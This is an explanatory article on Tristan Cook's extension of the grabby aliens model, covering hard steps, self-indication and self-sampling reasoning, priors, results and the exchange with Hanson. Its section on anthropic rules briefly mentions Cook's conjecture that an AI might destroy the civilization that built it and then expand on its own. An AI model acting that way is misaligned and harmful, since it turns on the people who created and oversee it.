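# Tristan Cook's grabby aliens model and what it implies about the stakes of human extinction

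## The question and the model Cook started from

A grabby civilization is one that expands at a sizeable fraction of light speed, visibly changes the space it controls and prevents new civilizations from arising there. Nobody has observed one. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, along with a statistical model of when such civilizations appear and how they divide up the universe.

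The model bears on how bad human extinction would be. People who think extinction would be overwhelmingly bad often point to the galaxies that humanity's descendants could settle, and tacitly assume that those galaxies would otherwise stay empty. These galaxies lie in the affectable universe, the region that something leaving Earth now could ever reach, which is about 4.5% of the observable universe by volume. If aliens would fill the space that humanity leaves empty, the loss from extinction depends on how many grabby civilizations there are, when they set out, and how much of this region they would eventually reach. It also depends on whether anything of value happens in a galaxy that aliens run, which no cosmological model can determine.

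Tristan Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, rebuilt Hanson's model with more components and worked out how many grabby civilizations to expect under several rival rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Cook began the project on a summer research fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case outcomes in the long-run future. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for forecasts of AI progress, supervised it. The EA Forum's *Grabby aliens* page dates Cook's post to 23 April 2022. That July, Hanson (2022), in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, called Cook's work "an impressive analysis" and disputed one of its criticisms. Cook's report mostly estimates the number of civilizations, and it was largely later writers who used those estimates to work out how much would be lost if humanity went extinct.

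### Hard steps and an early date

Hanson and Cook both start from an idea the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Carter treated the development of intelligent life from non-living matter as a sequence of steps, each with a constant chance of happening per unit of time. The origin of life is the usual candidate for one of these steps. Let *a* be the average time a step would take on a planet that stayed habitable forever. The step is hard if *a* is much longer than the time a planet like Earth stays habitable. Easy steps take roughly their average time, so they only shorten the time left for the hard ones.

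For a single hard step, the chance of success by time *t* is about *t*/*a*. Double the time and the chance doubles. Two hard steps in a row need two strokes of luck inside the same window, and the chance grows as *t*². With *n* hard steps it is approximately

*t*ⁿ / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ)

The difficulties *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the same for every planet of a given kind, so they cancel when two such planets are compared, leaving only *t*ⁿ. A planet habitable for 50 billion years is therefore about 10ⁿ times as likely to yield a civilization as one habitable for 5 billion, which is a factor of ten for one hard step and a million for six.

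Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A cell must typically collect six or seven very improbable mutations before it turns cancerous. Almost no cell ever does, yet about 40% of people develop cancer, because a body has some 30 trillion cells. The timing of cancers follows the power law, but there is no such check for planets, where we know of only one success.

That one success still yields a rough estimate of *n*. In the model, if every hard step on a planet happens in time, the steps are on average evenly spaced, even if some are harder than others, and the time left at the end is on average as long as each gap between steps. So each gap should be about the habitable window divided by *n* + 1. Hanson and colleagues put Earth's window at 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion of those remain, which gives *n* = 3.9. About 0.4 billion passed between the first habitable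 conditions and the first life, which gives 12.5, or anything from 5.7 to 26 given the uncertainty in that date. They settle on 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. The two estimates come from one planet and differ by a factor of three, so they constrain *n* only loosely, though it would take a considerable error to bring *n* down to 1.

Under the power law, when most civilizations in the universe appear depends on the maximum habitable duration, written L_max, which is the longest time any planet stays fit for life. The Sun will last about 10 billion years in all, but 95% of stars last longer, and the smallest red dwarfs may burn for 20,000 billion years. If planets of red dwarfs are habitable, L_max is enormous. Such planets are then more numerous than Earth-like ones, and each is far more likely to produce a civilization eventually. Nearly all intelligent civilizations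 (those at least as technologically advanced as humanity's) should therefore appear around red dwarfs trillions of years from now, whereas humanity appeared around a yellow star when the universe was 13.8 billion years old.

Hanson and colleagues calculated where humanity's date falls in the full sequence of arrivals. If L_max exceeds a trillion years, humanity is among the first 1% whatever the other settings, except when the calculation gives small stars much less weight and *n* is no higher than 1.5. With six hard steps and an L_max of only 10 billion years, humanity is still within the first 10.6%. Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that over 99% of advanced life arrives after today unless both *n* is below 3 and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years. This is hard to reconcile with the 10.6% result for short-lived planets. Being in the first tenth or so is only a little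 lucky, so humanity's early date is a severe puzzle only if long-lived planets can host advanced life.

Planets around red dwarfs may not be able to support advanced life. A planet must orbit close to a red dwarf to stay warm, which tends to lock one face toward the star and exposes the surface to flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that such arguments assume advanced life must follow something like Earth's path, and that most of these problems would hardly matter on an ocean world, for instance. The reply is reasonable but speculative, since no one has found life on an ocean world. A commenter on the EA Forum version of Cook's report used one of Hanson's formulas to raise an objection that is harder to answer. In that formula, the chance of completing the hard steps depends on a planet's habitable volume and energy supply as well as its time, all raised to the *n*th power. A planet around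 a small star may have more time but less volume and energy. Cook agreed that future models should include this.

### Expanding aliens as a deadline

In Hanson's own solution, planets around red dwarfs are habitable but will not remain undisturbed for trillions of years. If some civilizations become grabby, they will fill the universe long before then. A civilization that arises in empty space must therefore do so before the universe is full, and 13.8 billion years is an unremarkable date for such a civilization to appear.

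In this deliberately simple model, grabby civilizations appear at random places, with equal chances in equal volumes of space. The chance that one has appeared in a given volume by time *t* after the Big Bang grows as (*t*/*k*)ⁿ, where *k* is a constant that sets the timescale. They all expand in every direction at the same speed, *s*. They visibly change their territory, persist, and stop expanding only where they meet one another. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2014) had already used this geometry, treating expanding life like the bubbles that form and grow in a phase transition, such as steam bubbles in boiling water. Hanson's group added the hard-steps power law.

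To run the model, they scattered a hundred million candidate origins through a simulated box of space and time, with dates drawn from the power law. Starting with the earliest, they removed each candidate that lay where an earlier survivor would already have arrived. The remaining origins form one possible history of the universe. Changing *s* or *k* only stretches or shrinks its overall pattern, so the simulations need to vary little besides *n*.

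Each of the three parameters comes from a different observation. The power *n* comes from Earth's history, as above, with some adjustment because a large volume contains planets of many ages, so its power may differ from that of a single planet.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the timescale *k* from today's date. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that its place and time are a fair sample of where and when grabby civilizations begin. Humanity is then equally likely to hold any rank in the order of their births, which fixes the birth rate to within a factor of about two. They say this works even if humanity never expands, just as someone on a strange planet who can tell roughly how high they could jump has learned something about its gravity without jumping.

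The authors infer the expansion speed *s* from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations. In the simulations, these civilizations hold on average a third to a half of the universe at the dates when new ones are born, and their regions would mostly look far larger than the full moon. A civilization that expands at half the speed of light fills only an eighth of the volume its light has crossed, so observers in the rest of that volume could see it coming. At nine tenths of light speed it fills 73%, and most of the observers who could have seen it are gone or never existed because it has already taken their region. An empty sky is therefore good evidence against slow aliens but not against fast ones. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit badly, and the authors conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half of light speed. They concede that alien territory might look only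 subtly different from untouched space, in which case the inference fails.

Using all three parameters, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet a grabby civilization in 200 million to 2 billion years. Humanity is so far a quiet civilization. If grabby civilizations grow out of quiet ones, another civilization can have existed in the Milky Way only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations become grabby.

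Today's date supplies the puzzle that the model solves, but the authors also used that date to set the model's timescale. The model's good fit with that date therefore cannot count as a successful prediction. The case for grabby aliens rests instead on the idea that a theory becomes more credible when it makes humanity's position ordinary, which philosophers dispute.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

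Imagine two possible worlds, equally likely before anyone takes their own existence into account. The small world contains 10 civilizations, 1 of which is like humanity's in that it exists at the same date, on the same sort of planet, and sees no sign of aliens. The large world contains 1,000 civilizations, 10 of which are like humanity's. Which of the two worlds are we in?

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one reasons as if drawn at random from all possible observers, so each world is weighted by the number of observers in one's own situation. The large world has 10 civilizations in that situation and the small world has 1, so the odds are ten to one for the large world, a probability of 10/11 or about 91%.

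Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer reasons as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in their reference class, the set of observers they count themselves among. If the class is everyone in an intelligent civilization, and all civilizations are equally populous, then 1 in 10 members of the class is in humanity's position in the small world, and 1 in 100 in the large world. The odds are now ten to one in favor of the small world.

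So the same evidence supports opposite conclusions equally strongly. SIA favours worlds with many civilizations like humanity's, while SSA favours worlds where such civilizations are typical. The earliness puzzle is about typicality, so Cook reads Hanson's paper as implicitly using SSA, with intelligent civilizations as the reference class.

Both rules have problems. SIA favors theories that predict more people like oneself, even before considering any astronomical evidence. SSA depends on a reference class that nobody knows how to choose. If the class in the example includes only civilizations exactly like humanity's, every member is in humanity's position in both worlds, so the odds return to fifty-fifty.

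Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposed choosing actions without assigning anthropic probabilities. Someone who uses SIA with one decision theory can make all the same choices as someone who uses SSA with another, so behaviour alone cannot show which probabilities are right. Under anthropic decision theory (ADT), an agent keeps the original probabilities of the worlds, here one half each, and chooses the policy that is best given that all its copies will follow it too.

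Suppose each civilization like humanity's can buy a ticket, at price *x*, that pays 1 unit of welfare if the world is large, and all of them decide alike. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, weighs ten gains of 1 − *x* in the large world against one loss of *x* in the small one, and should pay up to 10/11. An average utilitarian divides by the number of civilizations in each world, so the gain becomes 10(1 − *x*)/1,000, the loss becomes *x*/10, and the ticket is worth at most 1/11. These prices equal the probabilities that SIA and SSA, respectively, gave to the large world. Armstrong found the same split in a standard puzzle, Sleeping Beauty, and noted that choosing a reference class becomes choosing whose welfare to average over. This is some progress, since people may know what they value better than they know which observers they might have been. But ADT can only be used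 to decide how to act, not to estimate how many aliens exist, and the decision depends on one's ethics.

Real cases are harder than the two-world example because grabby civilizations limit the count. The easier it is for life to evolve, the more civilizations like humanity's there are, up to the point where earlier arrivals have taken the space in which they would have appeared. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, showed that SIA therefore shifts belief toward worlds where few civilizations expand and expansion is slow. Lukas Finnveden, whom Cook also credits, had argued in 2019 that both SIA and decision theories akin to ADT, if combined with total utilitarianism, favour acting as though humanity will share space with aliens. He had also estimated how much of Earth's potential territory aliens would take. Cook's contribution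 was to apply SIA, SSA and ADT to a single model with the same starting assumptions, so that any differences in the results come from the rules.

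## How the model computes arrivals and expansion

Cook builds the model in two stages. The first calculates the rate at which intelligent civilizations would appear if none prevented others from appearing. In the second, some of them become grabby and expand, and the model excludes civilizations that would have appeared later in the space they occupy. Because the universe may be infinite, all counts are averages per observable-universe-sized volume, a sphere as large as the region visible from Earth today.

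### The arrival rate

The first stage produces α(*t*), the number of civilizations per billion years that would arrive in one such volume at time *t* after the Big Bang:

α(*t*) = *w* × γ(*t*) × *T* × ∫ *f*(*t* − *b*) × ϱ(*b*) × [1 − *H*(*t* − *b*)] d*b*

Here *b* is when a star and its planets formed. For each past date, the integral multiplies the share of suitable stars that formed then, ϱ(*b*), by the fraction of their planets still habitable at age *t* − *b*, and by the probability density *f* of a civilization emerging at that age. *T* is the total number of rocky planets. The factor *w* discounts planets that were unsuitable from the start, and γ(*t*) discounts planets in a hostile early universe.

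For ϱ(*b*), Cook uses a curve from Hanson and colleagues that peaks 12 billion years after the Big Bang, whereas star formation as a whole peaked at about 4 billion years. The later peak accounts for the supernovae and gamma-ray bursts that would have sterilized many early planets. Cook also accounts for gamma-ray bursts by including γ(*t*), which rises from a value *u* at the Big Bang to about 1 today. The model therefore seems to count the effect of gamma-ray bursts on early planets twice.

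The number of planets depends on the maximum habitable duration:

*T* = 5 × 10¹⁸ × √L_max, with L_max in billions of years

This gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ planets if none stays habitable beyond 10 billion years, and 7 × 10²⁰ if some last for 20,000 billion. The share of planets with lifetimes below *L*, written *H*(*L*), also grows as a square root, and the two roots cancel for planets like Earth, so raising L_max adds long-lived planets without removing short-lived ones. Hanson's group used nearly the same integral but scaled it to a total of 1, so theirs shows when civilizations arrive but not how many there are. Cook also needs the number to apply SIA.

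Planets in the model differ only in how long they last. The model doesn't include red dwarf planets that are habitable for just 5 billion years, as they might be if life could start only in some early window.

The density *f* describes the wait for a civilization, which has two parts. The quick steps, along with any wait for the planet to become habitable, take an expected total time *d*, the delay. The slow steps number *n*, and Cook treats them as equally difficult, each with an expected time *h*, the geometric mean of their actual expected times. Over periods much shorter than *h* this changes nothing, since only the product of the difficulties matters. With the delay included, the power law for the chance of finishing by age *t* becomes roughly

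(*t* − *d*)ⁿ / (*n*! × *h*ⁿ)

Delays reduce the chance of completing the hard steps more than proportionally. With five hard steps and 4.5 billion years available, a delay of 1.5 billion years uses up a third of the time and reduces the chance to 13% of what it would be without the delay.

Finally, *w* is the probability that a planet passes every try-once step. These steps are conditions that a planet has only one chance to meet, such as having the right composition. The model multiplies its result by *w*, so dividing *w* by a thousand has the same effect as dividing the number of planets by a thousand.

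### Eight uncertain inputs

Two more parameters govern expansion. *f*_GC is the fraction of intelligent civilizations that become grabby, and *v* is the speed at which they expand. Cook gives each of the eight parameters a prior, which is a probability distribution that doesn't yet take humanity's existence into account. Times in the table are in billions of years, *c* is the speed of light, and a log-uniform prior gives equal weight to every factor of ten.

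| Parameter | Meaning | Prior | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | number of hard steps | geometric, at most 20, with parameter 0.7 (bullish), 0.35 (balanced) or 0.2 (bearish) | 0 or 1; 1 or 2; 3 or 4 |
| *h* | typical difficulty of a hard step | geometric mean of *n* log-uniform draws from 1 to 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| *d* | total delay | log-uniform, 0.1 to 4.5 | 0.7 |
| *w* | chance of passing all try-once steps | 10^(−Exp(2)) | 0.04 |
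| L_max | maximum habitable duration | 5 + 10^(Exp(0.7)), at most 20,000 | 8 |
| *u* | habitability of the earliest universe relative to today | log-uniform, 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.99 | 10⁻⁵ |
| *f*_GC | fraction that become grabby | 10^(−Exp(0.4)), at least 0.01 | 0.5 |
| *v* | expansion speed | 10^(−Exp(0.43)), at least 0.01*c* | 0.5*c* |

Exp(*m*) here is a draw from an exponential distribution with mean *m*. This gives the median speed of 0.5*c* that Cook states, but treating *m* as a rate would give about 0.16*c*. The medians for *n* depend on whether the geometric distribution starts at zero, as Hanson assumes in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, or at one. Either way, the balanced prior gives only about a tenth of its weight to six or more hard steps, though six was the Hanson group's middle estimate.

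The three priors on *n* range from bullish about life (few hard steps and therefore many civilizations) to bearish (many hard steps and few civilizations). Cook chose the balanced prior so that the median number of civilizations, before any of them blocks another, is about one per volume the size of the observable universe, close to earlier estimates in the literature. Hanson objects that this is tuning rather than an expression of ignorance, and that the estimates of *n* omit evidence from Earth's history that led other researchers to higher values.

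Hanson also complains that the priors exclude slow expansion and cases where quiet civilizations far outnumber grabby ones. The complaint about speed is overstated, since about 9% of the prior lies below a tenth of light speed. The 1% floor on *f*_GC is a bigger restriction because it rules out the fractions below one in 10,000 that Hanson's group linked to a second civilization in the Milky Way. The floor matters most under SIA, which pushes *f*_GC downward.

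Cook reran the calculation with flat priors (uniform for *n* and log-uniform for the other parameters) and got broadly the same results, which addresses much of the worry about tuning. But the flat priors kept the same floors on *f*_GC and *v*, so the rerun doesn't test whether those floors affect the results.

### How far a civilization gets

A grabby civilization that sets out at time *b* and expands in all directions at speed *v* has, by time *t*, reached the volume

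*V*(*b*, *t*, *v*) = (4π/3) × (∫ *v*/*a*(*t*′) d*t*′)³

with the integral running from *b* to *t*. The scale factor *a* measures how much the universe has stretched: it is 1 today and will be 2 when the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. Dividing by it converts distance travelled into distance on a map that stretches along with space, so that galaxies keep their places on it.

The model keeps the expansion speed *v* constant, even though a thrown object would gradually slow down relative to the galaxies around it. Hanson and colleagues justify this by comparing the frontier to an aircraft under power. Settlers stop, gather local resources and launch again, so their speed is always relative to the matter nearby.

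As *a* grows, each further billion years of travel covers less of the map, and the total distance covered on it approaches a limit. In Cook's calculation, civilizations stop expanding by about 150 billion years after the Big Bang, whatever their speed. After that, they can travel only within groups of galaxies held together by gravity. A civilization that left today at the speed of light would eventually reach the whole affectable universe. At half that speed it would reach an eighth of it, because the volume reached is proportional to the cube of the speed.

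Starting late reduces the volume surprisingly little by comparison. Waiting 100 years reduces it by about 0.000002%, and waiting a billion years by about a sixth. This supports Cook's simplifying assumption that civilizations which become grabby do so immediately.

### How much space is left

The fraction of space that no grabby civilization has reached by time *t* is

*g*(*t*) = exp(−∫ *f*_GC × α(*b*) × *V*(*b*, *t*) d*b*)

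where the integral runs from the Big Bang to *t*. The formula comes from Olson's model of expanding bubbles. The integral is the average number of civilizations that would have reached a randomly chosen point by then. If births are independent of one another, the chance that none has reached it is e raised to minus that average. An average of 1 leaves 37% of space empty, and an average of 3 leaves 5%.

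Panspermia, the spread of life between planets, would violate the independence assumption because planets seeded with the same life could produce civilizations in clusters. Cook lists this among the things a better model should include.

Cook finds that only a narrow band of combinations of *n* and *h* gives a universe that ends up neither almost empty nor full, because the arrival rate is very sensitive to *h*. With six hard steps, halving *h* multiplies the arrival rate by 64. If the average number of civilizations reaching a point was 0.1, it becomes 6.4, and the empty fraction of the universe falls from 90% to 0.2%.

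Replacing *v* with the speed of light in this formula gives the fraction of space from which no grabby civilization is yet visible. That fraction is already zero in 16% of the bearish prior, 26% of the balanced and 44% of the bullish, so in those cases a grabby civilization would be visible from everywhere. The 44% figure suggests that the prior on *n* starts at one. If it started at zero, 70% of bullish worlds would have no hard steps, and the fraction would already be zero in nearly all of those.

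The corrected arrival rate is α(*t*) × *g*(*t*), the original rate times the fraction of space still open. In Cook's runs with light-speed expansion, the corrected total never rises much above a million civilizations per observable-universe-sized volume, no matter how easily life arises, because early arrivals take the space, though slower expansion leaves room for more.

Hanson points out that Cook never simulates civilizations arising and blocking each other, and worries that the formula wrongly treats their locations as independent. This doesn't seem to be a problem for the empty fraction. The formula does count civilizations that arise in territory others have already taken, but if all civilizations expand at the same speed, these latecomers can never expand beyond the territory of the civilization already there, so counting them doesn't change which regions are empty.

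The objection is stronger for the size of individual civilizations. Cook estimates each one's actual volume, after neighbours have blocked it, using an average that depends only on its starting date and speed. In a simulation, two civilizations that start on the same date could end up with very different territories, depending on how close their nearest rivals were. Hanson doubts that the simplification matters much, which is reasonable for averages but less so for the chance that a civilization from Earth ends up with an unusually small or large share.

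### A worked example

One of Cook's illustrations assumes five hard steps of 5,000 billion years each, a delay of 1 billion years, no try-once obstacles and no planet habitable for more than 10 billion years. It also assumes that every civilization becomes grabby and expands at the speed of light. With these assumptions, Cook reports 380 grabby civilizations per volume the size of the observable universe.

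As a rough check, multiplying the 1.6 × 10¹⁹ planets by each one's chance of producing a civilization, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ averaged over their lifetimes, gives about 230 civilizations. The count varies as the inverse fifth power of *h*, so if *h* is nearer 4,500 and was rounded to 5,000, that would explain most of the gap.

The affectable universe is 4.5% of the observable universe, so 380 civilizations in the observable universe would mean about 17 in a volume the size of the affectable universe. If they fill all of that volume, each gets about 6% of it on average. A civilization that left Earth today would get all of the affectable universe if it had no rivals, but with them it would get 24%, four times the average.

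Earth's share is large because humanity is early. Most civilizations in this example start later, when less space is empty and the expansion of the universe has put more space out of reach. About 6% of civilizations start earlier than Earth's and end up larger, since size in the model depends only on starting date once speed is fixed.

Cook uses volume as a stand-in for resources, which somewhat exaggerates the advantage of an early start. Gravity holds galaxies and clusters together while the space between them grows, so a civilization that reaches a cluster late still gets all of it.

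### Whether there are hard steps at all

Recent work in the Earth sciences bears on *n*. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that there may be no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex (eukaryotic) cells, animals, and humans. The main reason to think these improbable is that each seems to have happened only once.

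They could look unique for other reasons. The first lineage to make a breakthrough may have crowded out later ones, or other lineages may have made the same breakthrough and then died out without a trace. Biologists long thought that complex cells had turned captured bacteria into light-harvesting organs only once, over a billion years ago. Then they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Mills and colleagues note that only three such species are known, and that if these had lived and died out in the distant past, their fossils would not have revealed a second origin.

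On this account, humans appeared late because Earth could not support them until recently. Humans need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only the last 9% of Earth's history. The paper does not claim to refute the hard-steps model, and it acknowledges that the five candidate steps are spaced fairly evenly in time, as that model predicts.

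In Cook's terms, the proposal moves *n* to zero and *d* toward its ceiling of 4.5 billion years. Long-lived planets then lose their power-law advantage, which removes most of the earliness puzzle. But the empty sky becomes much harder to explain, because several times 10¹⁸ planets per observable-universe-sized volume would last long enough to produce a civilization. Other filters would have to stop all but about one in 10¹⁵ of them to leave a few thousand grabby civilizations.

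Mills and colleagues suggest that a planet's initial mass, composition and orbit might act as try-once steps, which would lower *w*. But Cook's prior assigns a probability of less than 0.1% to values of *w* that small. Anyone who accepts the proposal would have to widen that prior considerably or let *f*_GC fall far below its lower limit.

A more moderate revision comes from Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, which keeps the hard steps but adds the time Earth took to respond to them. Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, for instance, evolved perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. With total delays Δ and a habitable lifetime *t*_h, the last of *n* steps should come on average at

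(*n* × *t*_h + Δ) / (*n* + 1)

Humanity appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable lifetime. The best fit to this timing is four steps without delays, or between two and three steps with 1.5 billion years of delay. Both values are well within Cook's priors.

The revision weakens the earliness puzzle but doesn't remove it. With four steps and no delay, a planet habitable for 50 billion years has a 10,000-fold advantage over one habitable for 5 billion. With Watson's delay, the advantage is about 190-fold for two steps and 2,700-fold for three.

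Telescopes may eventually help settle the matter. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is a hard step, as Watson thinks, almost no other planet should have an oxygen-rich atmosphere produced by life. Mills and colleagues instead expect such atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Some lifeless reactions also release oxygen, so detecting it alone would not be enough, but oxygen together with methane would be strong evidence of life.

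## How the answer depends on anthropic assumptions

In a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Cook next weighs every combination of the eight parameters by how well it fits humanity's situation. The evidence starts with three facts about timing: humanity appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, Earth has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years, and it will stay habitable for about 1 billion more. Cook then adds one of two facts about aliens. The stronger is that we see no grabby civilizations, so no light from any of them has reached Earth. The weaker is that Earth is not inside a grabby civilization's territory, which would be true even if such civilizations were hiding or astronomers had overlooked them.

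The slower grabby civilizations expand, the more the two versions differ, because light from slow civilizations arrives long before they do. Cook leans toward the stronger version, citing a 2015 survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. The survey is weak support because aliens could use far less starlight than that, and 100,000 galaxies is roughly the minimum that Hanson's group expects a single grabby civilization to eventually control.

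### What each rule counts

All the anthropic rules start from the number of civilizations in humanity's position per observable-universe-sized volume. Cook calculates this number by multiplying the rate at which Earth-like planets produce civilizations at an age of 4.5 billion years by the fraction of space still open today. Under the weaker evidence, space is open if grabby civilizations have not reached it, and the stronger evidence adds the condition that their light has not reached it either.

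SIA weights each world by this number. SSA divides the number by the size of the reference class, and Cook tries two classes. The smaller class, implicit in Hanson's argument, contains observers in intelligent civilizations that have not become grabby. The larger also includes observers in grabby civilizations. Cook assumes that these would vastly outnumber everyone else, so with this class the divisor is the fraction of space that grabby civilizations eventually fill.

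On the stronger evidence, the probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe comes out as follows:

| Rule | Bullish prior | Balanced prior | Bearish prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, intelligent civilizations | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The choice of prior hardly matters under SIA because the number of civilizations varies so much between worlds. Of the million worlds Cook simulated, the best-fitting one has about 7,000 grabby civilizations per volume. Only 2.5% of its intelligent civilizations become grabby, so it has about 280,000 intelligent civilizations per volume. If the same share of civilizations were in humanity's position in both worlds, SIA would favor this world by 280 million to one over a world with one intelligent civilization per thousand volumes. In the best-fitting world, grabby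 civilizations already hold 22% of space, and there is an even chance that the first of them will become visible from Earth within 1.5 billion years.

SSA does not depend on the absolute number of observers, so worlds where life is extremely rare keep their weight. The same simulated world also had the highest likelihood under SSA with the smaller reference class, but worlds like it occupy only a small part of the range of possible parameters. Nearly empty universes occupy a large part, so their combined weight is greater. The fact that we see no grabby civilizations also rules out many crowded worlds. Cook's bullish prior gives humanity a 20% chance of being alone. Removing the 44% of that prior in which a grabby civilization would already be visible from everywhere raises the chance to about 36%. The rest of the rise to 64% comes from the lower weight on partly filled universes and the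 higher weight SSA gives to worlds where humanity is typical.

SIA also lowers the estimated fraction of civilizations that become grabby. Suppose two worlds each contain 7,000 grabby civilizations, but all intelligent civilizations become grabby in the first and only 1 in 100 do in the second. The same amount of space stays open in both, but the second has 100 times as many intelligent civilizations, so SIA favors it by 100 to 1. In general, SIA divides the prior probability of each fraction by that fraction, as Olson and Ord also found. Katja Grace called this the "SIA doomsday" argument in 2010, since it implies that a civilization like ours will probably never expand. A civilization could fail to expand without going extinct, and Cook notes that an AI might destroy the civilization that built it and then become grabby itself.

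If grabby civilizations simulate many civilizations like ours, most observers in our position are simulated. SIA then no longer favors a low grabby fraction, because only grabby civilizations run the simulations. The probability of being alone barely changes. It is at most 0.2% under SIA and between 64% and 95% under SSA with the larger reference class.

### Planets that outlive the Sun

The SSA results depend heavily on the maximum habitable duration, L_max, because humanity's early date is very surprising only if some planets stay habitable far longer than Earth. Cook writes in the report's summary that anyone certain that planets of longer-lived stars can support advanced life should conclude, under SSA, that grabby civilizations will probably reach our future light cone. The detailed results support this only for some priors. With flat priors on the other parameters and L_max log-uniform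 from 30 billion years upward, SSA over intelligent civilizations still gives a 59% chance of being alone on the stronger evidence and 40% on the weaker. Cook gave lower figures in reply to a reader, about 30% if some planets certainly stay habitable for at least 20 billion years and about 10% if the minimum is 50 billion.

A floor of 20 billion years gives a lower figure than a floor of 30 billion, probably because the lower figures use the balanced prior. The flat priors allow hard steps to take up to 10⁴⁰ billion years, which puts most of their weight on nearly empty universes. The affectable universe is also much smaller than the observable universe, so if the observable universe contains only one or two other civilizations, they would probably lie outside the affectable one.

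The result holds even under a prior that is nearly certain that L_max is high. Cook also tried a prior centered on 500 billion years, with only a 0.3% chance that L_max is below 10 billion. Updating with SSA raised that chance to 55% and gave a 58% chance that humanity is alone. Under SSA, humanity's own position is strong evidence that long-lived planets are barren, and it would take astronomical evidence to overrule it.

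So far the astronomical evidence is mostly unfavorable to life around red dwarfs. *Stellar impact on exoplanetary atmospheric evolution and habitability* (2026) explains that planets in a red dwarf's habitable zone may have received X-ray and ultraviolet doses orders of magnitude higher than Earth's, which can strip away an atmosphere. According to *JWST COMPASS Program* (2026), most of the rocky red dwarf planets studied have shown no strong sign of an atmosphere, including ten that astronomers examined using starlight that passed the planet's edge. But many of the targets were poor candidates for life. Earlier measurements of heat from these planets focused on strongly irradiated worlds, according to *GJ 3929 b as the First Complete Rocky Worlds DDT Data Set* (2026), and astronomers are now observing cooler ones in a 500-hour survey with the James Webb Space Telescope. *JWST-TST DREAMS*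 (2025) describes how patches on the changing surface of the star TRAPPIST-1 contaminate the signal from TRAPPIST-1 e, a planet in its habitable zone.

One possible exception is LHS 1140 b, a habitable-zone planet 5.6 times as massive as Earth, but whether it has an atmosphere is unknown. In July, *Helium escaping from the atmosphere of a nearby rocky exoplanet* (2026) reported helium around the planet, although a second observation in 2025 had found none. In August, *No Helium Detected in LHS 1140 b from Four JWST NIRISS/SOSS Transits* (2026) reported none in four further observations. The original signal may have been spurious, or helium may be detectable in at most half of the planet's transits. A review from the same month, *Exploration of Exoplanet Atmospheres with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026), concludes that only the most massive rocky planets of red dwarfs are likely to have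 kept their atmospheres.

These observations favor a low L_max and so strengthen the SSA case for being alone, but only slightly, because under the power law a few planets that stay habitable for very long can outweigh all the rest. With two hard steps, a planet habitable for 5,000 billion years is a million times as likely to produce a civilization as one habitable for 5 billion. Even if only one red dwarf planet in 10,000 could support advanced life, such planets would eventually produce most civilizations unless something stopped them. And even if every red dwarf planet is barren, planets around orange dwarfs, which last 15 to 30 billion years, could reach the 20-billion-year minimum at which Cook's estimate falls to 30%.

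In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson finds it only "modestly surprising" that humanity orbits a star as large as the Sun, and he accepts that planets of smaller stars face more obstacles. Cook's main conclusion under SIA, that grabby civilizations are almost certain, holds whether or not red dwarf planets are habitable.

### The exchange between Cook and Hanson

Cook first criticizes how Hanson's group estimated the number of hard steps, *n*. They relied partly on the billion or so habitable years Earth has left, which amounts to comparing humanity with civilizations on planets that last about as long as Earth. Cook agrees that this comparison favors roughly three to eight hard steps. But humanity is not especially early among those civilizations, because star formation is winding down and they will all appear within about 50 billion years.

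To show that humanity is early, Hanson's group compared it with all civilizations, including those on long-lived planets. Cook argues that they should have used the same comparison when estimating *n*. If L_max is large, the best estimate of *n* is then one, because with many hard steps almost every civilization would arise on a planet that lasts longer than ours. The earliness puzzle arises only if both *n* and L_max are large, and Cook concludes that the two are incompatible.

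Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this calculation leaves out grabby aliens and so only repeats his group's earlier point that, without a deadline, either *n* or L_max must be low. Cook's full model includes the deadline, but Hanson argued that it favors a low L_max because of its priors. Half of Cook's prior lies below about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median planet lifetime at 5,000 billion. The prior centered on 500 billion years did not persuade him either, because about 60% of the resulting probability fell on universes with less than one grabby civilization per volume, far too few to create a deadline.

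Hanson then separated two reasons why SSA favors a low L_max. First, a higher L_max adds planets unlike Earth, so each hundredfold increase makes humanity's planet ten times less typical. This modest effect applies with or without grabby aliens. Second, under the power law, long-lived planets would produce nearly all civilizations if there were no deadline, which would make humanity's planet far less typical. Hanson argued that a deadline cancels this much larger effect, because civilizations can't arise on those planets in the extra time.

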